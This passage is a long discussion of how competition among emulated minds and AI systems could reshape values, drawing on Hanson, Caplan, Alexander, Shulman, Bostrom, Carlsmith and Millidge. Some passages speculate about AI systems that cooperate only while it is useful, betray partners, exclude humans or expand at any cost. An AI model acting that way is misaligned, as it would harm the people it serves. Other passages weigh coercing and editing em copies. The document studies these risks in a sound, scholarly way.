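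Hanson expects the selected minds to be able, focused and devoted to work, more like Olympic medallists than drudges. He expects ems to be less neurotic and less interested in sex than people today, and more conscientious, agreeable, religious and law-abiding. He also expects them to fear death less, for economic reasons. A copy might have a small chance of earning a fortune and a large chance of running out of money, after which its landlord would evict it from its hardware. Many people would refuse such a gamble, but Hanson expects evolution to favour those who regard losing one copy as no worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk.

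But Hanson doesn't expect selection to favour a simple love of copying. Ems who copied themselves for its own sake would be numerous for a while and then run out of money, while those shy of copying would dwindle. The lineages that lasted would treat copies, training and leisure alike as investments, and would give up "frills" that didn't pay. The wish for children is the hardest case, because Hanson thinks it is very deeply ingrained, yet raising a child would nearly always be a worse investment than copying an adult. Almost no children would be raised, though the surgeon's em might go on wanting them for a long time.

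Poverty would also change ems' motives. Hanson argues that foragers valued leisure, tolerance and self-direction. When their descendants took up farming, social pressure led them to value hard work, conformity, religion and obedience instead. As industry made people rich, that pressure eased and they drifted back towards forager values. Since ems would be poor, he expects something like farmer values to return.

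Caplan objects on Econlib that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, and that the rich tend to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replies that he meant the cultures of rich and poor nations, where he finds strong correlations. Even so, the comparison with farmers is loose, because farmers conformed partly out of fear of famine, disease and raids. An em in a pleasant virtual house would face none of these dangers, though it might fear eviction just as much. The prediction about work seems safer than the one about religion, because a farmer's attitude to work would clearly help an em pay its rent.

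### Would the most docile people win?

Caplan expects selection to go much further than Hanson does. He asks why employers who copy a hand-picked few wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint.

In a later post on Econlib, Caplan argues that most people would not see ems as human, and the law would not treat them as human. At first, humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, he argues, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves would be ignorance of what each worker can do, because an owner who sets quotas too high ends up punishing people who are already doing their best. Copying would remove much of that ignorance, since an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieved, and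 threaten all the others with horrible pain if they did worse. Docile workers would be cheaper still, because their owner would not have to spend anything on frightening them. Caplan notes on Econlib (2016) that slaveholders used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", and that emulation would achieve the same result faster. This prospect doesn't upset him because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

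In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today but would still be recognisably human. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians have no trouble understanding them. He thinks the few hundred most productive people alive are the best guide to ems, and threats of pain don't drive those people. The research he has read on motivating workers finds such threats useful only for the most routine and physical jobs.

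Caplan replies on Econlib (2016) that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, worked in fear of execution, and quickly built a bomb. He accepts that most Soviet and Nazi slave labour was unproductive, but says the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

This is a fair point about research, but one weapons programme is weak evidence for a claim about most jobs. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that slave owners used full control and frequent pain mainly for tasks such as mining, rowing galleys and picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs more often kept some discretion and some of their earnings. Buyers in the American South paid more for artisan skills and for guarantees against sickness and running away. Hanson found no price data on docility itself, but psychologists associate docility most strongly with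 neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. However, the premium for slaves who would not run away does look like a premium on something close to docility. The first ems would also be high earners who had volunteered for a scan that destroyed their brains, and they would be unlikely to volunteer for slavery. Hanson admits that this offers little protection later, because if the law allowed it, copies of one enslaved em could fill every job for which slavery was efficient.

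Subsistence wages weaken Caplan's case because an owner would save almost nothing by withholding pay. A free em costs its employer little more than the $1 an hour for its hardware, and an enslaved em needs the same hardware. Slavery would be profitable only if fear or docility produced better work than willingness does. Enslaved ems would also be hard to monitor. As Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment on Caplan's post, an owner who checked on fast ems once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time (nearly three years at a thousand times human speed). Other ems could do the checking, but the owner would have to trust those ems.

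In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he and Caplan agree that competition would select the most productive combination of people, mental adjustments and training. He challenged Caplan to name any workers who are both robot-like and outstandingly productive, and to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged the pages to be 80% wrong. Hanson counted the same verdicts as 63%, or 31% without the disagreements that came from seeing ems as robots. Much of their disagreement about the em world is therefore about what makes people work well. Hanson has the better evidence for most skilled jobs, though all of it comes from workers who could not be copied or edited.

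### What employers might edit out

Hanson remarks in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that Alexander is as gloomy about competition as Caplan. Alexander's reason is different, since he worries more about what employers would do to the people they chose than about whom they would choose.

Hanson thinks ems might suppress their sexuality, because sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. The adjustment would work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and that he would expect such an edit almost as soon as ems existed. Edits to ems could be much more precise than drugs, because engineers could apply them to one small region of the brain and would have no body to worry about. They could also test each edit on thousands of copies and restore any that went mad. Hanson's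 point that nobody understands the brain's spaghetti code is less reassuring if engineers can run that many trials, because they would not need to understand much.

Alexander's next example is stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate but whose main drawbacks are addiction and harm to health. An employer that could restore its workers from saved copies could keep them all on a targeted version of these drugs all day. If an em's thoughts drifted from its contracts to philosophy, its employer would raise the dose rather than fire it.

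The most serious edit would be to the brain's reward centres, which make some experiences feel good and worth seeking again. If ems controlled their own reward centres, they could feel as pleased as they liked, with or without leisure. If their employers controlled them, ems might never think, or want to think, about anything except their current task. Alexander considers this far more abject than slavery. Widespread disgust would not prevent it, because employers could ignore the 99% of people who refused and copy the 1% who agreed.

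Alexander places this world on a spectrum that ends in the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve human life, its workers want to support their families, and a parent buys the car to take a child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the shareholders with banks run by software, and sells its batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials to other such companies. Each step is profitable, but by the end the economy is growing quickly and nobody in it wants anything it makes. He thinks an economy of fully edited ems would differ only in that the workers would look vaguely human.

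In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful human nature is. Evolved behaviours exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. Breaks raise productivity even among highly motivated workers. People whose minds wander neglect the immediate task but notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. His best example is Alexander himself, who writes long, careful essays on top of a demanding full-time job. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make Alexander much more productive, and thinks many copies of him, pretty much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy.

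This is a good argument against expecting employers to produce crude, single-minded workers in the early years. It does less to show that people would keep what they care about, because an employer needs only the function those things serve and may be able to get it more cheaply. For example, Alexander quotes figures from Hanson's book for the value of rest. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so roughly a tenth of the working day should go on breaks. But Alexander also describes a way round this using Hanson's own assumptions. A surgeon who performs five operations a day, with nothing carried over to the next day, could have one good night's sleep and then be saved. When the em tires, its employer deletes it after the current operation and starts the rested copy again, which gives the employer the full benefit of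 sleep without letting the em sleep again.

Redirecting a motive can also amount to losing it. If the surgeon's em worked best when it loved somebody, an employer might shift its affection from the surgeon's children to the rest of the operating team. The children would have lost their father, even though the em could still love and Hanson could fairly say that competition had preserved an ancient human trait.

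Finding such edits would be profitable. A reader of Hanson's blog calculated that if an edited em needed 10% less computing for the same work, and the edit's inventors charged 5% of its wages as a licence fee, they could collect 5% of a whole industry's wages until someone found a better edit. Hanson claims that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive, but this claim is about the early em era, and he offers no assurances about the long term. He and Alexander may therefore both be right, about different periods.

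### Superorganisms

Shulman expects competition to favour ems who don't mind being deleted. He defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and argues that such groups would outcompete ems who care mainly about themselves.

People work far better at some times than at others, so an employer could regularly save the state of the surgeon's em and find the state in which it worked best. The employer would start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards, freeing the hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A group could also speed up training by trying different kinds of teaching on thousands of copies, keeping the copy that learned most and deleting the rest.

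All this requires an enormous number of deletions, and a self-concerned em would rather escape. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion because a close relative would carry on. Shulman thinks some people already hold views of this kind. In one survey, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. That case involves a person's own successor, and it would be harder for an em to die for a copy that split off from it the night before. But other beliefs could also lead ems to accept deletion. Copies of a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects.

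Copying would also make loyalty easier to check. An employer could put copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged temptations, and could inspect their software directly. The results would apply to every later copy at the moment it started. Copies would soon begin to diverge as they had different experiences, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the same state. One lineage of copies could then staff an army or a civil service with billions of workers whose motives never changed.

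Saving an em would preserve its inherited values rather than let them drift. The surgeon's exact mixture of motives on one good morning could last as long as anyone had a use for it. But competition would determine which ems were saved, and employers might have edited them heavily beforehand.

At subsistence wages, even a small advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computing, and the advantage Shulman describes is much greater than the 10% in the earlier example. He also imagines two powers that each have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first would completely destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Self-concerned individuals would probably not attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than ordinary deletion and replacement, because it could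 build new hardware from the spoils of war.

The contrast is less sharp if self-concerned ems keep backups somewhere safe, because those who regard waking from a backup as survival might also accept heavy losses. A superorganism whose members are willing to die might also have peaceful aims and no wish to attack. Still, a group that can accept losing nearly all its members is hard to deter. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to dominate unless a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, controlled the competition. He suggests choosing and testing the first ems for benevolence, since their characters might be the ones that become permanent.

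### What it costs to share values

Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he notes that nature and human organisations both achieve strong loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. For example, a brain is better integrated than a family, and a firm is better integrated than a nation. He suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that every part of a large system can store using almost no resources. If values are instead closely connected to the rest of a mind, then minds that adapt to different circumstances will also come to want different things, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

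He also thinks that resetting ems to one saved state would slow innovation. Suppose one copy of the surgeon's em spends a year learning to repair heart valves and another spends it operating on children's spines. There may be no way to merge them. The group can keep two versions, whose values will diverge, or it can go back to a single version that is worse at both jobs. Evolution has also already strongly favored humans who are loyal to their teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

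Ordinary institutions could secure most of the gains that Shulman describes. Farmers who couldn't get enough from their land have long gone hungry, and this didn't require them to love the rivals who displaced them. An em could agree to the terms of its life before its employer created it, including how much it starts with and that it will end when it can no longer pay. Employers would look for people who accept such deals peacefully, but that takes far less selection than producing devotion to a group. Ems would need enforceable property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, and applying those rights within a lineage would take little extra effort.

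Hanson's reply works better against lineages the size of a civilisation than against smaller ones. He adds that intensively trained workers in the same job will often be copies of one em and will find it somewhat easier to agree. For short, standard tasks, where a worker learns nothing worth keeping, resetting the worker loses little and Shulman's method looks efficient. Contracts also have a weakness, because an em that willingly accepted its terms may later want to live, and someone then has to enforce the agreement. Selection would favour ems that don't resist being ended. So on both accounts ems would have to accept their own endings calmly, and the accounts differ mainly over whether ems would also give up their private aims.

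### Would the workers enjoy it?

Hanson asks people to look at the em era from the inside before they condemn it, and he expects that most ems would be glad to exist. Many would remember a lot of leisure. Alexander describes a case where one em goes on holiday every day, and every morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in good spirits. But there would be a thousand days of work for each day of holiday, so the copies' memories are weak evidence of how most of the ems' time feels.

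Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging whether such work would be enjoyable by imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. Surveys of people today are slightly more relevant. Respondents around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and report more good moods than bad ones. But an emulated mind's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated market, the owners of capital would choose the setting that gave them the best return, so the moods of emulated minds would depend on which moods are most productive.

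Nobody knows whether edited ems would be happy. Moderate happiness seems to have served humans well in most times and places, but Bostrom points out that what suited hunter-gatherers may not suit edited ems. One possible reason for human cheerfulness is that it signaled that a person was healthy, well liked and confident about the future. If an em's employer had no use for that signal, cheerfulness might be a waste of energy. Joyful workers may be more prone to flights of fancy, and in many jobs an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be more productive. Bostrom imagines a life like running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles, with the next break, which is also death, 49 years away. But he also says the best state for most work may be "joyful eagerness", in which case the em economy could be close to paradise.

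Pleasant surroundings would not guarantee that ems had good lives. Virtual mountain palaces and beaches would be cheap, and one participant in *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, argued that ems might therefore be poor without pain, hunger, cold or sickness. Another replied that wherever luxury distracted ems who cared about it, they would lose out to ems who were completely indifferent to it. Hanson's evidence that many of today's most productive people seem to enjoy their work gives some reason for hope. But those people chose their work and can stop, so they are weak evidence about an em whose owner can separate effort from enjoyment.

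Bostrom would like someone to be able to intervene if things go badly, and suggests letting ems choose to stop existing if life becomes worse than nonexistence. This option would help only ems who could still want to use it, and an owner who can set an em's mood might be able to remove that wish.

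## Whether good values can hold their share under long-run competition

Employers in an em economy would change minds on purpose, by choosing whom to copy and what to edit. Over longer periods, a population's values can also shift without anyone intending it, because the minds that multiply fastest make up a growing share of the total. This could happen to trained AI systems as easily as to ems, even if every mind had full legal control over itself.

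*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives two reasons not to assume that evolution will keep leading to good outcomes just because it began with unconscious specks and led to language, reason and art. First, our ancestors may simply have been lucky. If life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it arose, observers could exist only on the remaining planet, and they would still look back on a long history of progress. Second, even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the same process could later lead to a bad outcome.

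The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses an analogy with fish to make the second point in *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on ForeCast, the podcast of the research group Forethought. Small fish give rise to middle-sized fish, which could give rise to big fish that eat them. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced middle-sized fish and still want it to stop there.

### Motives that no longer fit

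Bostrom starts by noting that people don't try very hard to reproduce. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and hardly any men do this. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to make them reproduce. Contraception then let people have sex without having children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human motives suit conditions that no longer exist.

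If technology stood still, evolution would probably close the gap by giving people a direct wish for descendants or by making them dislike birth control. Cultural change might close it sooner. Hutterite women, whose Anabaptist sect treats a large family as a blessing, have nine children on average. Such changes are slow in humans because a child takes about fifteen years to mature, but minds that can copy themselves would not have this delay.

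Settling space would not support a growing population for long. Even a civilisation that expanded at the speed of light would gain territory at a rate proportional to the square of the time since it set out, and a population that doubles at regular intervals must eventually outgrow that. Bostrom concludes that today's combination of plentiful resources and little interest in reproducing is probably temporary. He describes two ways it might end badly, though he doesn't claim that either is likely.

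### The mindless outsourcers and the joyless workers

Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" are ems that hire out parts of their thinking. An em that does its accounts once a month has little reason to maintain its own arithmetic if a firm rents out a better arithmetic module by the second. It could then hire a language module, and later an executive module that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. Standard modules work together more easily, so the market favors them. Ems that insist on doing their own thinking gradually lose ground to those that outsource it.

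Long-run competition could produce an intricate economy of modules that is enormously productive but benefits no one, because nothing in it is conscious. Bostrom compares such systems to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for the humans in them.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to assume that minds about the size of a human's will remain the best design, though they may if the parts of a mind need to fit one another very closely. Biological brains can't copy skills to one another or exchange large amounts of data, and the best design might look quite different without those limits.

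In the "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but give up jokes, friendship, parenting and music, because the most successful way to live is endless repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. These workers resemble the edited ems that worried Alexander, except that no employer has to edit them. Eudaemonic agents, Bostrom's term for conscious minds that pursue things such as love, play and art for their own sake, lose out in both scenarios.

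Bostrom doubts that the need to show off would protect much art and play. Some human music, dancing and wit may have evolved for reasons similar to the peacock's tail, which peahens judge by its quality because only a healthy male can spare the resources to grow a fine one. Future minds might also need to advertise their strengths. But much display in nature is about winning mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates. They could also prove their worth with fewer resources. Banks already check a borrower's accounts rather than their watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would leave even less need for display. Much display is also worthless in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth, and signalling of that kind would add no art to the future.

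### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that outsourcers make up 1% of a population, and that their numbers grow 2% faster per generation than everyone else's. Their odds, meaning their numbers divided by everyone else's, start at 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies those odds by 1.02:

odds after n generations = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.02ⁿ

The outsourcers reach half the population when the odds equal 1, which requires 1.02ⁿ = 99. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.02, or about 232 generations. Another 232 take them to 99%. Growing from 1% to half would take about 4,600 generations with an advantage of 0.1%, and about 25 with an advantage of 20%.

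For humans with 25-year generations, 232 generations would take 5,800 years, roughly the time since the first cities. Minds that copied themselves once a month would go through that many in 19 years. The shift would also be easy to miss at first, because the outsourcers would still be under 7% of the population after 100 generations. Anyone who waited for clear evidence of a problem would have let more than two-fifths of the time pass.

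The result depends only on relative growth, so the side losing share may still be doing well by its own standards. Suppose the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 1% per generation, and the outsourcers' wealth grows by 2% per generation relative to theirs. After 464 generations, the eudaemonic agents are about a hundred times richer than when they started, but their share of total wealth has dropped from 99% to 1%.

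Bostrom distinguishes two ways that eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose what they own and die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of a growing total. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because others would have used up nearly all the space, matter and sunlight that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgement depends on caring about how much is lost. Someone who mainly wants a good civilisation to exist somewhere could be fairly content with 1% of a galaxy if its owners could keep it, though Bostrom doubts that they could.

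### Copying the winner's strategy and spending later

The arithmetic assumes that caring about art or love slows an agent's growth, which may not be true of patient agents. Suppose one powerful AI wants a universe full of happy lives and another wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, factories and defences while the contest lasts, so the first can do whatever the second does until the contest ends, and only then build something different. The two would grow at the same rate, and if the first started with 30% of the resources, it would finish with about 30%.

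AI researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

People might decouple their values from competition by having AI systems compete on their behalf. Carlsmith expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive against advanced AI, but he points out in the interview with ForeCast that highly competitive AI systems could still work for human values. A family can similarly employ a night guard without being good at fighting. Two rival countries could leave trading, building and defense to their AI systems while their citizens took decades to think about what they wanted. The competition would then affect neither side's conclusions. If this decoupling worked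 perfectly, selection would stop changing what people care about.

Perfect decoupling would have a drawback, because competition sometimes corrects mistakes. A community whose bad reasoning led it to insane conclusions would normally lose influence to more sensible communities. But if its AI systems protected its share whatever it believed, it could devote a large part of the universe to a project that nobody would want on reflection.

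Decoupling also suits some values better than others. An AI that wants happy lives to exist at some point can wait a million years, but the surgeon's em can't put off evenings with his children until the competition is over, because by then they will have grown up. A large part of what people care about is tied to particular people and times. Patient agents would keep their influence, but if only patient values held their share, much of the human mixture of values would be lost.

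### Where the copying breaks down

Carlsmith gave a talk in July 2025 on whether goodness can compete, and the ForeCast interview returns to its main argument. He distinguishes two problems that people often conflate. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides would rather spend the money on something else, so each would gain from an enforceable agreement to stop. Better technology for making and checking promises might well make such an agreement possible. In the second, harder problem, one side's values give it an advantage and it does not want to stop.

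Scruples are the most familiar competitive handicap, since an agent that won't lie or steal can't copy a strategy that relies on lying and stealing. In other cases an agent could copy the strategy but would hate the results. If the most productive political system exploited miserable workers, an agent that cared about suffering would have to either lose ground or cause suffering itself. Some hope that liberal societies will always be the most competitive, but Carlsmith replies that they have competed for only a couple of centuries and against few of the possible alternatives.

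Agents with good values may also have to protect biological humans, who need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while a paperclip maximiser has no similar need. An agent that wants to deliberate before acting may lose unclaimed territory to one that launches its probes at once. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. If physics allows anyone to start a chain reaction that destroys everything it reaches, even a small group could be dangerous, and matching its growth would be no defence.

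Having to check successors is a less obvious disadvantage, and probably a more general one. An agent with definite values has to make sure that each new copy, upgrade or distant colony still shares them. An agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip most of those checks. If the checks slow growth by 2% per generation, the less careful agent's share grows from 1% to half in 232 generations, as the outsourcers' share does. But an agent that never checked would soon have descendants with nothing in common with it, so selection would probably favour some intermediate amount of care. Even then, the values of the whole population would continue to change, which rules out perfect decoupling.

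Better technology would make checking easier. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfect, and Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" for deliberate changes. Before an upgrade, an em would appoint a trusted copy of itself with the power to reverse the upgrade if the original would not have approved of the result. This would work well for a single upgrade but would be harder to rely on over thousands, because the overseer would eventually have to judge a mind far beyond its understanding or be upgraded itself.

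Each of these failures occurs only against certain rivals, and some bad value systems would have scruples and vulnerable dependants of their own. Because Carlsmith can choose any value system as the competitor to good values, the strategy-stealing assumption is almost certainly false as a claim about every possible rival. It could still be roughly true of the rivals that actually appear.

### Locusts

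Carlsmith worries most about rivals that value growth for its own sake, which he called "locusts" in the talk. Suppose a civilisation arrives in a new galaxy and can burn most of it to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. A locust would do so, while even a paperclip maximiser would refuse because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Nobody could bargain with the locust to prevent the waste, because it loses nothing it cares about by burning the galaxy.

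A 1% difference in speed matters a great deal between neighbouring galaxies, which are millions of light years apart. A traveller who is 1% faster would overtake one with a ten-year head start after about 1,000 years. But if everyone can travel at close to the speed of light, nobody can go 1% faster. The size of the danger therefore depends partly on engineering facts that nobody knows yet.

Whether good values keep their share also depends on whether settlers could defend what they reached first. One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that they could, because anything in space is far away and hard to attack, and so put the expected loss from ignoring locusts at roughly 20% of the future's value. This estimate assumes that everything is lost if defence fails and nothing is lost if it succeeds. Assuming no loss looks too optimistic, since defences protect only what someone has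 already claimed, and locusts would do most of their damage by reaching unclaimed places first. Another writer is unsure whether competition will keep reshaping values indefinitely, but thinks it more than 30% likely. Comparing the minds that would result to an unknown alien species, this writer guessed that their future would be about a tenth as good as one that humans controlled. Both estimates are personal guesses, and they can't be compared directly, because the second assumes continued competition while the first allows for the chance that defence works.

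Carlsmith doubts that a locust world would be mindless. A successful locust would have to build excellent spaceships and outthink its rivals, so it would understand the universe extremely well. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world would contain plenty of consciousness. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, though he is less sure of that. Beauty and kindness to the weak seem even less likely, since neither has an obvious use in competition. He thinks such a world could well be terrible. But he came to regret the word "locust", because it invites people to treat a wide range of ambitious agents as vermin.

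Even if moral truths exist and intelligent minds can discover them, intelligence alone would not ensure that good values survive competition. Carlsmith compares morality with mathematics. Getting mathematics right makes people more powerful today, but suppose a false belief about one branch of it helped them win. Strong enough selection would then produce minds that were brilliant at everything else but were wrong about that branch, or knew the truth and ignored it. The same could happen with morality. Chalmers's hope that reason might lead successors to better values therefore depends both on Kant being right that reason leads to morality and on moral action being little disadvantage in competition.

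### Whether competition produces good values

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge defended competition, arguing that human values look arbitrary only if we forget where they came from. Affection helped our ancestors keep allies, and curiosity and play helped them explore. Anger and envy helped them punish cheats and restrain anyone who was becoming too powerful. Societies turned these drives into kindness, honour and justice by putting them into words and teaching them to children. Since harsh competition produced these values in humans, it might also produce values we would recognise among many AI systems of similar strength, which would also gain from working together.

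Millidge also doubts that a single type would take over. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that seems to offer few separate niches, yet they remain extremely diverse. Biologists explain part of such diversity by frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes common. Other species evolve to exploit it or defend against it, much as weaker countries form alliances against a strong one.

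This would change the earlier arithmetic considerably. Suppose the outsourcers have a 2% advantage when they are rare, but it falls steadily to zero as they approach 30% of the population. Their share would then rise towards 30% and stay there. The figure of 232 generations relies on the simplifying assumption of a fixed advantage, which is probably often false over such long periods.

Diversity alone would not make the future good, however. A future economy could contain thousands of kinds of unconscious module, each with its own niche, and still be one of Bostrom's empty worlds. Frequency dependence would protect eudaemonic agents only if they had some competitive advantage when rare.

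A similar objection applies to Millidge's argument about cooperation. Companies have reputations, keep promises and form alliances, but hardly anyone would value a world that contained companies and no people. AI systems could cooperate very well with one another and leave humans out. Humans are a discouraging precedent, since they cooperate on a vast scale but have mostly treated weaker species as food, labour or pests.

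Critics of the talk also distinguish caring about a friend from being friendly because it is useful. Evolution made people care about their friends directly, perhaps because our ancestors could not work out case by case when loyalty would benefit them. An AI with more foresight might cooperate whenever that was useful and betray its partners as soon as it was not. It could also explore because exploring is useful, without any love of play. Even where evolution does build in a social instinct, that instinct might be very different from ours, just as crabs and mice evolved different legs for walking.

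Millidge accepts much of this. In the talk, Millidge lists the conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve: agents of roughly equal power, gains from trade, memory of past dealings, good communication, and limits on computing that make simple rules worth following. AI systems may not meet these conditions. One system might become far stronger than any coalition of the others. Systems might also be able to read each other's code, which would leave little need for trust, or merge, which would leave no separate agents to treat fairly. Millidge told critics that competition can produce goodness but does not always, and that the cooperation it produces need not include humans.

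Human evolution weakens the claim that competition must always strip away everything of value. But it is poor evidence of how likely good values are to survive, because it is a single example and the only beings around to call it a success already value what it produced. Millidge also thinks a world without competition would be worse than people suppose, because minds under no pressure would drift at random, and most random changes would not be an improvement by anyone's standards.

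### What selection would favour in the end

Hanson also thinks competition produced human values, and he expects it to replace most of them. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that evolution has always selected creatures that behave roughly as if they wanted as many descendants as possible in the long run. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and desires they barely understand. A mind that knew it wanted descendants could work out what to do in unfamiliar conditions, where old habits fail. Hanson predicts that, given enough further evolution, our descendants will value having descendants and know that they do. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

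This prediction is compatible with his expectation that ems who loved copying for its own sake would go broke. An agent that wanted descendants over the long run would invest carefully and make copies only when they could cover their own costs.

Hanson also applies the argument to altruism. Suppose someone spends her savings on a bridge that thousands of people use. If this leaves her with fewer descendants, and leaves fewer people who share the habits and ideas that led her to build it, later generations will contain fewer bridge builders. He asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts now and fewer later. One could answer that the bridge also helps other generous people or inspires new ones. Hanson would reply that these effects count only if they are large enough to make up for what she gave away.

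The strategy-stealing assumption offers another reason to doubt the prediction. An agent that loved music could behave exactly like one that wanted only descendants, while making sure that its descendants loved music too. Selection would favour neither agent until the music lover spent resources on music. If the competition eventually ends, with every star claimed and securely defended, the music lover can spend everything it has saved. If the competition never ends, any spending on music reduces its share, and there may never be a good time to start. Agents that put off enjoyment for long enough might also come to value saving for its own sake, as some people who work hard in order to retire early find that they can't stop working.

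Much therefore depends on whether competition could end. Carlsmith tells ForeCast that it might, but that conquering every star would not be enough, because any civilisation has parts, and parts that vary can compete, much as cells in a healthy body can turn cancerous. People who are very pessimistic think that ending all selection would take "fractal totalitarianism", with control at every scale. Carlsmith doubts that this would be necessary, since most forms of competition are harmless.

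### Changing which minds multiply

Bostrom thinks that if the default course of evolution is bad, only deliberate control could change it. He considers two methods. The first is to prevent fitness-maximising agents, which give up everything else to multiply, from ever arising. Perfect copying would stop accidental mutations, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine, and nobody could foresee every result. Banning all such change would freeze society, which he regards as a bad outcome in itself. A ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they had the chance.

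He prefers to alter the fitness function, meaning whatever determines which types multiply. Laws and customs already influence this. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds without banning useful machines that threaten nobody. In the earlier example, taking just under 2% of the outsourcers' wealth once per generation would cancel their advantage, so an annual levy would be unnecessary.

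Bostrom doubts, for three reasons, that people who value eudaemonic minds could preserve them just by paying for them privately. First, more productive agents might steal from less productive ones, openly or by getting laws changed in their favour. Second, eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their own values. If one in a thousand adopted other values each generation and nobody switched back, half would be gone after 693 generations, even if their rivals grew no faster. Third, the long-run survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, so even if a million people wanted it, each could leave the others to pay.

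A single country could not solve the problem alone. If one country used taxes to keep half its wealth in eudaemonic hands, and so grew 1% per generation while an equally large neighbour made up entirely of outsourcers grew 2%, the neighbour would be 99 times larger after about 466 generations. The policy would only move the selection from individuals to countries and roughly halve its speed. The country's leaders might also foresee this and abandon the policy early, in which case the damage would come long before the neighbour had outgrown it.

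Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could hold such a policy in place, because it would have no outside competitors to overtake it if it grew slowly. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. A war might produce a singleton by accident. If coalitions could bind their members permanently, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on favorable terms and be safe afterwards, but Bostrom would rather reach the same result without a war.

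He acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Unlike slow selection, a bad singleton could do its harm at once and might leave nobody able to correct it. Carlsmith similarly fears that rules against dangerous competitors would appeal to anyone who wanted to suppress ordinary rivals, and that a civilisation without pressure or accountability might stop learning. He expects the best futures to require real limits on competition, like those existing economies place on violence, but he wants those limits to leave room for values to grow in ways that people today might find uncomfortable.

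A further difficulty, on Hanson's argument, is that selection would continue under a world government. Agents would then multiply by gaining influence over that government, so a growing population would have the skill and motive to weaken the levy on outsourcers. Hanson thinks the only real escape is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He rejects this because it would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, risk slow decay, and fail as soon as the civilisation met expanding aliens that had not restrained their own evolution. He allows that there may be conditions under which the agents that reproduce most also do best by other values. Bostrom's taxes are an attempt to create those conditions, but Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain them for very long.

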